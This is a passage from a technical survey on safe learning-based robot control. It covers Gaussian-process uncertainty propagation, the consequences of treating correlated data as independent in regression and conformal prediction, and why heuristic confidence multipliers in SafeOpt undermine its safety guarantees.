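where S is the covariance of the predicted change in state, and C is the covariance between that change and the previous state. C accounts for the fact that the change depends on where the robot is. It does not account for the fact that the robot got there under the same model error, which is the term that Ridderbusch and colleagues found missing. Moment matching therefore avoids linearising the GP but still treats its errors as independent.

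The shield's safety theorem assumes that the predicted means and covariances bound the true error at every step of the prediction, but the supporting argument relies on a bound for the GP's error one step ahead, at a known input. The argument does not account for the approximation made by treating model errors as independent from step to step.

Goodall compared the predictions with functions sampled from the GP, whose errors stay consistent from step to step. But the main comparison, with 5,000 samples, tested only whether the distributions had a Gaussian shape, which doesn't show that their width was right. The evidence on width is a plot of 50 samples from one cart-pole state, all of which fell inside the 99.99 per cent regions. If the true spread of one variable were one and a half times the predicted spread, about 1 per cent of samples would fall outside its limits at a given step, and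 all 50 would still fall inside more often than not.

The shielded robots had some safety violations early in training, while the GPs were still poorly calibrated, but none at the end of training in any of the ten simulated tasks. The tasks also limited the harm that treating errors as independent could do, because the backup controller applies feedback throughout the prediction. In the hardest task, which used a hopping robot, the shield overrode the policy at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot safe.

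Sampling would have taken much longer. A 20-step prediction for the cart-pole took 1.7 seconds with moment matching and 36 seconds with 5,000 sampled functions. Those 5,000 samples would still be too few to confirm a risk as low as 0.01 per cent, which takes about 46,000 samples without a failure for 99 per cent confidence.

### When the assumption does little harm

Feedback can make the independence assumption almost harmless. For a system x(k+1) = ax(k) + θ with a constant model error θ, the true long-run spread is √((1 + a)/(1 − a)) times the spread predicted under independence, or 6.2 times for a = 0.95. If the controller reduces a to 0.5, the factor falls to 1.7 and the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true state 75 per cent of the time. At a = 0.2, coverage is 90 per cent. If the controller overshoots, a is negative, so the constant error partly cancels itself and the planner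 overestimates the spread.

Frequent replanning helps because each new measurement clears the error that has built up in the predicted state. However, the coverage that matters for safety still depends on how many steps the robot needs to avoid danger. In the example, coverage is 84 per cent for a robot that can stop within two steps, but 36 per cent for a car that needs 20 steps to brake, however often it replans. Replanning also leaves the model error in place. To remove it, the robot has to update its model, which is easy when a run of one-step errors has the same sign.

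The independence assumption also matters less if ordinary noise dominates, because that noise is independent from step to step. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten times σ, long-run coverage is 91 per cent in the example with a slope of 0.95.

### Risk per step and risk per run

Even a planner with correct spreads may not know the chance of a violation over a whole run. Planners often limit the risk separately at each step, as Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri do, because limits on the joint risk are harder to compute. With a risk of 5 per cent at each of 20 steps, the risk for the run depends on how the violations overlap:

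- 5 per cent if they all fall in the same runs;
- 64 per cent if they are independent;
- up to 100 per cent if no run has more than one.

A constant model error can make the robot violate the limits at every step or at none. In the example with a slope of 0.95, suppose the limit at each step lies 1.645 true standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 5 per cent risk of crossing it. The robot then crosses all 20 limits if θ is above 1.645σ and none otherwise. The 5 per cent is the chance that the robot has a bad model. If it does, it will fail every time it repeats the manoeuvre, until it learns a better model.

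A designer who does not know how the violations overlap can use Boole's inequality to bound the risk for the run by the sum of the risks per step. Goodall does this in the shield's theorem, where a risk of 0.01 per cent per step over 200 steps gives at most 2 per cent per run. This bound is reliable only if the risks per step are right. Suppose the planner in the example must keep the risk to at most 5 per cent over 20 steps, and so allows 0.25 per cent at each. If it computes its limits as if the errors were independent, the true risk for the run is about 26 per cent.

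Like Koller and colleagues, the designer can also avoid dividing the risk among the steps. Scampicchio and colleagues explain that if a controller satisfies the constraints for every function in a set that contains the true dynamics with 95 per cent probability, the risk of violating them at any point in the run is at most 5 per cent, however long the run is. The set has to come from a confidence bound that holds at all states and commands at once.

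## What if dependent data are treated as independent samples?

Correlation in the training data can make a learned model's uncertainty estimates wrong even one step ahead. A drone that logs its motion 100 times a second for ten seconds collects 1,000 measurements, but if one gust lasted most of the flight, they contain much less information than 1,000 separate experiments would. The same problem arises after learning, when a designer uses a robot's past prediction errors to certify how large its future errors will be.

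### Where regression assumes independent noise

In a Gaussian process, the term λ²I in the formulas for the mean and variance encodes the assumption of independent noise. The identity matrix I has zeros off its diagonal, so the noise in different measurements is treated as uncorrelated. Scampicchio and colleagues derive this term from a measurement model in which every noise value is an independent Gaussian draw. The usual method for choosing the kernel settings relies on the same model, so correlated noise can cause errors in both places. The variance formula treats the data as more informative than they are, and the optimiser may attribute slowly varying noise to the dynamics and set λ too low.

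Bayesian linear regression, which learns the coefficients of a fixed set of basis functions, has the same weakness. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues give, the inverse of the posterior covariance is

(prior covariance)⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ

where φ(z) contains the values of the basis functions at one sample, σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over all samples. Every sample adds its full share of information. If someone pastes a second copy of the log into the dataset, the variance roughly halves, although nobody has measured anything new.

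Safe learning methods build on these variances. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), for example, assumes independent Gaussian noise when it computes its confidence band for the unknown dynamics. Real robots break the assumption in several ways:

- A low-pass filter mixes each sensor reading with earlier ones. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds and 100 readings a second, it gives neighbouring noise values a correlation of about 0.9.
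- A state estimator corrects its estimate a little at each step, so an error in the estimated velocity can last for many steps.
- A delay pairs a measured motion with the wrong command. The resulting error depends on how the command has changed, so smooth commands produce smooth errors.
- Wind, temperature and battery voltage change slowly, and may be nearly constant during a run.

### How much a correlated record is worth

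Suppose a robot measures a constant, such as the drag at one speed, n times. Each measurement has noise variance σ², and noise values d steps apart have correlation ρᵈ. The variance of the average is

(σ²/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ^|i−j| = (σ²/n) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − d/n) ρᵈ]

where the last sum runs from d = 1 to n − 1. For a long record, the bracket approaches 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The average is therefore as accurate as one from

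n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent measurements. This number is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 measurements count as about 53, and the error bar should be √19, or about 4.4, times as wide as the independence formula gives. A nominal 95 per cent interval that ignores the correlation contains the true value only about 35 per cent of the time.

Faster sampling makes this worse. In the next table, a robot records for ten seconds, and its noise correlation decays with a time constant of 0.1 seconds.

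| Readings per second | Samples | Effective samples | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 82% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 11% |

No sampling rate gets more than 50 effective samples out of this record. To get more, the robot has to record for longer.

Filtering doesn't make the average more accurate either, although it makes the data look less noisy. If the raw noise is independent, a filter that creates a correlation of 0.9 also cuts the noise variance by a factor of 19. The effective sample size falls by the same factor, so the average is as accurate as before. The mistake is to divide the smaller variance of the filtered data by the full number of samples.

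For some correlations, assuming independence overestimates the uncertainty, which errs on the safe side. If a robot computes velocity from the differences between noisy positions, an error in one position shifts two consecutive velocities in opposite directions. The average of 1,000 such velocities therefore depends only on the first and last positions, so the formula for independent samples makes its error bar about 32 times too wide.

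The error in a fitted slope depends on correlation in the input as well as in the noise. If the input and noise are independent of each other and have step-to-step correlations r and ρ, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of (1 + rρ)/(1 − rρ). When r and ρ are both 0.9, the error bar should be about three times as wide as the usual one, which assumes independent samples. If the experimenter draws a fresh random command at every step, r is zero and the usual error bar is right, because slow noise then raises the responses to high and low commands equally often.

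A designer who knows ρ can correct the GP by replacing λ²I with λ²R, where the entry of R for samples i and j is ρ^|i−j|. Schoellig and colleagues write the GP formulas with a general noise covariance matrix, so the algebra stays the same. A cruder correction is to keep only every 20th of the 1,000 samples. The remaining 50 carry about as much information as 39 independent samples, so treating them as independent makes the error bar only about 12 per cent too narrow.

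Neither repair can separate a slow disturbance from the dynamics if the robot visits each state only once. A drone that flies from left to right while the wind picks up may wrongly learn that the air resists more on the right. It would have to fly the route again at another time to tell whether the added resistance came from its position or the wind.

### When dependence does no harm

The states a robot visits are always dependent, because each one follows from the last. A learning robot also chooses its experiments based on earlier results. An error bound can still hold in both cases if the noise is unpredictable.

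Take the regression y(k) = θz(k) + ε(k), where the input z(k) may depend on everything that happened before. The least-squares estimate misses θ by S/V, where S is the sum of z(k)ε(k) and V is the sum of z(k)². Suppose the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number s

E[exp(sε(k)) | the past and z(k)] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2)

In words, whatever has happened so far, the next noise value averages zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The quantity exp(sS − s²σ²V/2) then starts at 1, and its expected value never rises as data come in. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

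S/V ≤ ln(1/δ)/(sV) + sσ²/2

for any positive s chosen in advance. With σ = 0.1, V = 100, δ = 0.05 and s = 2.45, the estimate exceeds θ by at most 0.024. If the inputs had been fixed beforehand and the noise were Gaussian, the limit would be 0.016. The robot may therefore choose its inputs as it goes, at the price of an error bar about one and a half times as wide. In GP models, similar arguments affect the size of the scaling factor β.

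Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, show how well least squares can do with a single trajectory. They study linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t) + η(t) in which the noise η is independent from step to step. Earlier analyses relied on the mixing time, which is roughly how long a system takes to forget where it started, and treated samples that far apart as nearly independent. Such bounds get worse as a system approaches instability, because it forgets more slowly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the true error gets smaller. For a single state with slope a safely between −1 and 1, it scales as

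√((1 − |a|) log(1/δ) / T)

after T steps. A system that forgets slowly accumulates noise, which pushes its state far from zero. These large states make the slope easy to see against the noise of any single step. The standard large-sample formula √((1 − a²)/T) puts numbers on this for 1,000 steps:

| Slope a | Effective samples for the average state | Typical error of the fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
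| 0.5 | 333 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.004 |

The last record gives the best estimate of the slope, but a designer who judged it by the effective sample size of its states would think it nearly worthless. *Learning Without Mixing* covers systems whose next state depends only on the current one, and *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) finds the same effect when the next state depends on several earlier states.

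On a nonlinear robot, however, larger states also mean more bias from curvature.

The theorem needs noise that nobody could predict from the past, and correlated noise breaks this condition. Suppose a loop overshoots, so that x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) + e(k), and the disturbance e has a step-to-step correlation of 0.9. The current state then contains clues about the next disturbance, and least squares attributes them to the dynamics. With unlimited data, the fitted slope converges to

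(−0.5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.73

After 1,000 steps, the usual formula gives a slope of 0.73 ± 0.04, which has the wrong sign. If a designer then adds the command u = −0.73x to cancel that slope, the true slope changes from −0.5 to −1.23, and a stable system starts to oscillate with growing amplitude.

Measurement noise causes a related bias, because the error in one measured state appears in the output of one sample and the input of the next. If the noise variance is a tenth of the state's variance, a true slope of 0.95 is estimated as 0.86.

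For the overshooting loop, the designer can make the noise unpredictable again by adding the previous state to the fit. The correct equation is then x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + 0.45x(k−1) plus independent noise. This equation predicts well, but a robot with a slope of 0.9 and a noise correlation of −0.5 would give the same two coefficients. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to vary the commands and include the previous command in the fit.

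### Restarts and their limits

A few months before *Learning Without Mixing*, Dean and colleagues had avoided dependent samples by using restarts. In their analysis, the experimenter resets the system to zero, runs it for T steps with random commands, and repeats this N times. The estimate uses only the last transition of each run. These transitions are independent, so ordinary regression theory applies, even to unstable systems, but with runs of ten steps the method discards nine tenths of the data.

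Dean and colleagues acknowledge that engineers would do better to use all the data, and that the paper's guarantees do not apply if they do. They offer the bootstrap instead. But this bootstrap simulates independent Gaussian noise, which is the assumption it would have to test. For the overshooting loop, it would simulate a system with slope 0.73, refit the slope many times, and produce estimates with a small spread around 0.73.

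Restarts alone do not remove this bias, because the last state of a ten-step run still depends on the earlier disturbances of that run and so predicts the next disturbance. Single-step runs from chosen starting states remove it if the experimenter picks the states in random order, so that falling battery voltage does not affect one group of states more than another.

Xin, Chiu and Sundaram (2022), in *Learning the Dynamics of Autonomous Linear Systems From Multiple Trajectories*, analyse many short runs of a system that receives no commands. If the starting states average zero, the error in the learned dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of runs, for both stable and unstable systems. Recording longer runs does not increase N.

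Ahmadi and colleagues don't use probability. They start with a set of possible models and keep every model that is consistent with the measurements. Some of their results allow for measurement errors up to a known bound. Correlation in the data cannot invalidate the remaining set, but it can stop the set from shrinking. Suppose a sensor measures a constant with an error of at most 0.1. If the error is +0.05 in every reading, the set of possible values is still 0.2 wide after a million readings.

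### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction drops the Gaussian assumption but keeps a form of the independence assumption. Scampicchio and colleagues list it among the alternatives to a GP's uncertainty estimates. A designer might use it to certify a bound on how far pedestrians will stray from their predicted positions. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

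1. Train a predictor on one set of data.
2. Apply it to n new cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and let q be the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For the next case, predict a value within q of the predictor's output.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If these cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent probability of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any predictor, although a bad one produces a large q.

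The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 99 independent calibration cases and continuous errors, a particular robot's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The 90 per cent is also an average over situations, so a robot that covers 97 per cent of cases in quiet corridors and 62 per cent in crowds has 90 per cent coverage if a fifth of the cases occur in crowds.

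A designer who counts dependent time steps as separate cases can overstate the coverage. Suppose 20 runs of 50 steps give 1,000 errors, but the error is constant within each run. For 99 per cent coverage, the procedure picks the 991st smallest error, which is the error of the worst run. A new run is worse than all 20 earlier ones with probability 1/21, so the coverage is about 95 per cent, and the chance of a miss is almost five times as high as claimed. The designer can fix this by scoring each run by its largest error and counting runs instead of steps. The interval then covers a whole run, but a 99 per cent certificate needs at least 99 runs.

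### How much coverage a shift can cost

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change between calibration and use. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their theorem says

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ dᵢ

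Here dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the full list of errors and its distribution after the new case is swapped with calibration case i. The weight wᵢ is 1/(n + 1) in the standard method. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

As an example, suppose wear changes a robot's behaviour slowly, so that cases j trials apart differ by at most 0.001j in total variation. With 99 calibration cases, the possible loss is

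(2 × 0.001/100) × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 0.099

and a nominal 90 per cent interval is certain to have at least 80 per cent coverage.

Barber and colleagues also let the designer give older cases less weight. If a case's weight is multiplied by g with each new trial, the loss under this kind of drift is at most 2 × 0.001/(1 − g). For g = 0.95 that is 0.04, which raises the guarantee to 86 per cent. After a sudden change, such as a move to a different building, the loss is at most gᵏ, where k is the number of independent cases recorded since the change. With g = 0.95, it takes 45 new cases to bring this below 0.1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, restates the theorem for data with any joint distribution and also recommends giving recent data more weight.

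Weighting helps less when the target coverage is high. The new case also gets a weight, roughly 1 − g, and the interval becomes infinitely wide if that weight exceeds α. A finite 99 per cent interval therefore requires g above 0.99, which puts the drift bound in this example above 0.2. The guaranteed coverage is then less than 80 per cent.

The theorem gives a worst case, so Barber and colleagues also measured coverage with a target of 90 per cent. The table gives the average coverage, with the average interval width in brackets.

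| Data | Standard method | Weighted interval | Weighted interval and weighted model fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, exchangeable | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity transfers in Australia | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

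The standard method lost 5 to 7 points of coverage on average, and considerably more just after each sudden change. Randomly shuffling the electricity data returned the method's coverage to 89.9 per cent, which confirms that the order of the data caused the loss. Weighting the interval alone recovered most of the lost coverage by making the interval wider. Weighting the model fit as well gave narrower intervals than the standard method in all three cases with a shift, because the model adapted to the changes.

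Barber and colleagues prove that, for a correct linear model with independent noise, the loss shrinks as data accumulate, even when the inputs depend on one another. Similarly, in the regression results above, dependent states did no harm as long as the noise was unpredictable.

### A planner that changes what it predicts

Wear and weather change regardless of what the robot does, but a robot among people also causes distribution shift itself. Its designer collects calibration data while it drives one way, computes an interval, and gives the interval to the planner. The robot then drives differently, and people react to the new behaviour, as do any other robots that plan around it.

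Suppose a delivery robot keeps 1.5 metres away from pedestrians during calibration. The pedestrians' sideways deviations from their predicted paths are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so the 90 per cent interval is ±0.33 metres. After calibration, the planner passes 0.33 metres from each predicted path. People step aside or hesitate when a robot comes that close, and the standard deviation rises to, say, 0.43 metres. The interval then covers 55 per cent of deviations instead of 90. Some misses are not dangerous, because the person steps away from the robot.

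The total variation distance between the old and new deviations is 0.36. Because all the calibration cases come from one distribution, coverage can fall by at most this distance, to 54 per cent. The bound is almost exact here, but the designer could not have computed it beforehand without knowing how people would react. Weighting recent cases more heavily doesn't help on the first day, because every recorded case comes from the old behaviour. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the data.

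Recalibrating with the new data changes people's behaviour again. In this example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 − 0.2c metres when the robot keeps a clearance of c metres, with a minimum of 0.2. The second interval is ±0.71 metres, which is too wide and covers 95 per cent. The third covers 88 per cent, and the interval eventually settles at ±0.62 metres, with the intended 90 per cent coverage. If people react more strongly, the interval may never settle. With a standard deviation of 1.25 − 0.7c and the same minimum, it alternates between ±0.33 and ±1.68 metres, and coverage alternates between 25 and almost 100 per cent.

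The designer can avoid this circularity by fixing the clearance first and then testing it. If the robot keeps 0.7 metres away in 59 independent runs and nobody strays further than that from the prediction, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of someone doing so in a given run is below 5 per cent. This result holds only for the same clearance and planner, and for people like those in the test.

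The measurements by Barber and colleagues do not show how large this effect is on a physical robot. Besides the simulated and electricity data, they used county results from a US election, where coverage fell to 74 per cent when all the calibration cases came from the Eastern time zone. The intervals in these datasets do not influence the next observation. Measuring the effect on a robot would require calibrating under one planner, switching to another, and counting both misses and collisions.

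### Weighted, robust and adaptive methods

Barber and colleagues describe several other ways to handle a shift, whose guarantees differ. One, published by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, uses weights to correct for covariate shift. It assumes that the shift changes how often each input occurs but not the response to a given input. This can work for the delivery robot if the robot's plan is one of the inputs. If close passes make up a quarter of the calibration runs but three quarters of the new planner's runs, each close pass in the calibration data gets a weight of 3 and each distant one a weight of 1/3. The method needs these ratios to be correct, and it fails if the calibration data contain no close passes.

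Robust conformal prediction, proposed by Cauchois and colleagues in 2020, keeps its coverage guarantee for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. If the distance is total variation, a designer who wants 90 per cent coverage and allows for a shift of 0.05 must compute a 95 per cent interval. The shift of 0.36 in the pedestrian example is larger than the allowed miss rate α, so no finite interval would guarantee the desired coverage.

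Adaptive conformal prediction, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), corrects itself during use. After each step, it updates the level αₜ that it uses for the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. Adding up these updates over T steps gives

number of misses = αT + (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/γ

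The level cannot fall below −γ, because once it reaches zero the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, there are at most 110 misses in 1,000 steps. This bound holds for any sequence of events, even when people react to the robot.

The formula does not limit when the misses happen. In the worst case, a robot spends 900 steps in an empty hall, where its predictions are so good that the interval shrinks to nothing, then enters a crowd and misses 100 times in a row, which still meets its 10 per cent target exactly. The guarantee also depends on allowing infinite intervals. A planner that receives one will find no acceptable path, and if the designer caps the width to keep the robot moving, the bound on the number of misses no longer holds.

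| Method | What the designer must supply or assume | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Exchangeable cases | Each new case, averaged over calibration sets |
| Fixed weights | Weights chosen in advance | Each new case, minus a loss that depends on the unknown shift |
| Covariate-shift weights | Correct ratios between old and new inputs; unchanged responses | Each new case |
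| Robust | An upper limit on the shift | Each new case, if the limit is right |
| Adaptive | Feedback after every step | Only the share of misses over a long run |

Whether a long-run average is good enough depends on how much harm a miss does. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use the adaptive approach to search for good settings while limiting unsafe trials. An established method called SafeOpt guarantees, with high probability, that no trial is unsafe, but it needs a known bound on how irregular the safety function can be. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need this bound. It limits the share of unsafe trials over the whole search to any level above zero that the designer chooses. If the safety measurements are noisy, the limit holds with a probability the designer also chooses, and the method needs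 a known bound on the tail of the noise. A limit of 10 per cent over 50 trials allows five unsafe ones, which may be acceptable for a gripper that drops plastic cups but not for a drone that flies near people.

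## What if a proven confidence bound is replaced by a constant?

A robot's controller usually has a few numbers to tune, such as the feedback gains of a drone. Each trial runs on the real machine, so it takes time and can cause damage. Bayesian optimisation keeps the number of trials small by fitting a Gaussian process (GP) to the scores of the settings tried so far and using it to choose the next one. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires every trial to score at least a given threshold. Its best-known method is SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015), whose safety proof depends on a multiplier β that comes from a theorem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues wrote that all the earlier implementations they knew of replaced the theorem's value with a heuristic, such as a constant.

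### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Let f(θ) be the true score of a setting θ, and h the threshold. The designer supplies at least one setting known to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

1. It updates the GP and computes the band μ ± βσ for every setting on a grid.
2. It extends the safe set. A setting θ′ joins if some setting θ already in the set has a lower bound of at least h + L‖θ − θ′‖, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f.
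3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could still be the best one and settings whose trial could make the set larger.
4. Among these, it tries the one with the widest band.

A variant popular in robotics does not use L and admits every setting whose own lower bound is above h. In both versions, safety depends on the second step. SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting if the band contains f at all settings and after every trial, but if the band is too narrow, the safe set can include settings that damage the robot.

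### Where β comes from

The theorem needs a limit on how irregular f can be, and it measures irregularity with the reproducing-kernel norm, or kernel norm. A kernel k defines a family of functions that are weighted sums of bumps, f = Σ aᵢ k(·, θᵢ), or limits of such sums. The norm of such a sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)

The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes sharply within a fraction of the kernel's length scale. With a squared-exponential kernel of height 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over many length scales has a norm of at least 1.4. If it falls that far within a tenth of a length scale, its norm is at least 20.

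Without measurement noise, the error bound follows in two lines. The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the measured scores, with weights qᵢ, so its error is the inner product

f(θ) − μ(θ) = ⟨f, k(·, θ) − Σ qᵢ k(·, θᵢ)⟩

The second factor has norm σ(θ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(θ) − μ(θ)| ≤ ‖f‖σ(θ), so β is simply the norm. With noise, one of the tightest versions that Fiedler and colleagues discuss is

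β = B + (R/λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

B is an upper bound on ‖f‖, and R is the conditional sub-Gaussian parameter of the noise, which bounds its standard deviation. K contains the kernel values between the settings tried, λ² is the noise variance used in the GP, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The determinant measures how much information the trials have provided. For B = 10, R = λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is 13.7 after one trial. After ten trials, it is 17.4 if the settings are widely separated but only 14.0 if every trial uses the same setting.

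### Why implementations use 2, 3 or 4

Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations with β fixed at 2, 3 and 4.

One reason to use a constant is that the proven value can stop the search before it starts. In the example with β = 13.7, the GP's uncertainty at the setting just tried is σ = 0.1, so the band reaches about 1.4 below the predicted score. SafeOpt can certify other settings only if the first one is predicted to beat the threshold by more than that. With β = 2, the required margin falls to 0.2. Older versions of the theorem were even less practical because they had large constants and terms that were hard to evaluate. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that this may explain why engineers turned to heuristics.

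The other reason is that nobody knows the norm. As with a Lipschitz constant, no finite set of measurements can confirm an upper limit on it. Mathematicians have many ways to express the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety relies on such a limit.

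As in the pendulum experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues, with a β of 2 the confidence band holds with high probability only for each setting separately, but SafeOpt needs it to hold for all settings at once and after every trial. The designer also cannot find a better constant by trial and error, because that would mean allowing the crashes that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

### How often β = 2 fails

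Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band on its own. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. The GP used the correct kernel. On average, the band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. This is probably because the measurements came from the interval from 0 to 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, the GP returns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the band is ±2 whatever the measurements. If a function goes beyond ±2 there, the band fails with practically every data set. Many of these failures would be harmless in SafeOpt,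 because such a wide band usually reaches below the threshold and keeps the setting out of the safe set.

Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried at least one unsafe setting. None did with the proven β and the correct norm of 10, but 1,338 did when the proven formula used a norm of 2.5. These counts match the worst cases in the paper's summary of 100 functions, so a typical function produces far fewer unsafe runs. The summary gives the following figures, with 10,000 runs per function.

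| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Proven β, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Final performance is the true score of the setting that the algorithm ranks highest, on a scale from 0 per cent (the threshold) to 100 per cent (the highest possible score).

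With the norm set to 2.5, the failure rate averaged over a hundred functions is 0.86 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent. But the theorem guarantees at most 1 per cent for every function with a small enough norm, and an engineer tunes only one robot at a time. If that robot's score resembles the worst function, more than one in eight tuning runs will include an unsafe trial.

The proven bound lowers performance by about six points when the norm is right and twelve when it is set to twice its true value. These figures probably understate the loss, because each run began at a random safe setting on the same hill as the maximum, so even a run that never moved could score well. The proven band stopped almost a third of the runs from starting, although an earlier study by Fiedler and others had found that proven bands were often not much wider than heuristic ones.

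Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with the computed β "Real-β-SafeOpt". The theorem holds again for this version, but the designer still has to supply the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show why this is difficult, using a function of norm 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when they set the norm to 1, and did not find the maximum in the available trials when they set it to 25.

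### When the kernel is wrong

A norm is defined only for a particular kernel, which the designer also has to choose. The kernel's length scale matters most, and if it is too long, there may be no correct value of B. Under a squared-exponential kernel, a bump whose length scale is shorter by a factor of √2 or more has an infinite norm. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt in such a case, with an assumed length scale of 2.7 instead of the true 0.9. They set B to the function's norm under the correct kernel. Even without measurement noise, more than 30 per cent of the trials were unsafe over a substantial part of the run. More noise made SafeOpt safer in their tests, because it widened the band.

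With Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, a wrong length scale keeps the norm finite but can make it much larger. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel and a single tuning parameter, a length scale four times too long can raise the norm by a factor of up to eight. Fiedler and colleagues tested an error of this size and found unsafe runs with Real-β-SafeOpt. They report that 12.57 per cent of all runs were unsafe, but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function, and these figures are inconsistent. When they used a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn-3/2 functions with the right length scale, the results hardly changed.

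Optimisers often re-estimate the length scale during the run, which the standard safety proof does not cover. The new estimate can also be misleading, because a safe optimiser never collects data in the unsafe region, where Tokmak and colleagues expect the most abrupt changes.

A designer who can give a range for the length scale can use the shortest value in it. For the squared-exponential kernel, this keeps every candidate function in the family, but the norm bound B has to grow by a factor of (ℓmax/ℓmin)^(d/2) for d tuning parameters. If the longest and shortest values differ by a factor of four, B doubles for one tuning parameter and grows 64-fold for six. The designer still needs an initial norm bound to scale up.

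Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed a gradual version in 2019 that shortens the length scale and raises the norm as the search goes on, so that the family of functions eventually includes the true one. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee safety and does not indicate when the family has become large enough.

### Safety from a slope limit

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the GP for safety. After measuring a score y at θ, it adds every setting θ′ with

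y − E − L‖θ − θ′‖ ≥ h

to the safe set, where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at θ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so f(θ′) must be at least h. The result holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The GP only decides which of the safe settings to try next. The designer can set β to 2, or change it during the run, without affecting safety.

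LoSBO still relies on L, the bound on the slope, and E, the bound on the noise. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, a trial scores 0.5, E is 0.1 and L is 2. LoSBO may then move up to 0.2 away. A more cautious L of 4 reduces that distance to 0.1, while an L of 1 increases it to 0.4, where the score could be as low as −0.4 if the true slope can reach 2. E also has to be a hard limit, which Gaussian noise does not have. If E is set at three standard deviations, there is a 2.7 per cent chance that noise raises at least one score in 20 trials by more than E allows for.

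Engineers can interpret the slope bound L more easily than a kernel norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption is reasonable in each application. Estimating L from trials does not solve the problem, because those trials would have to be safe before L was known.

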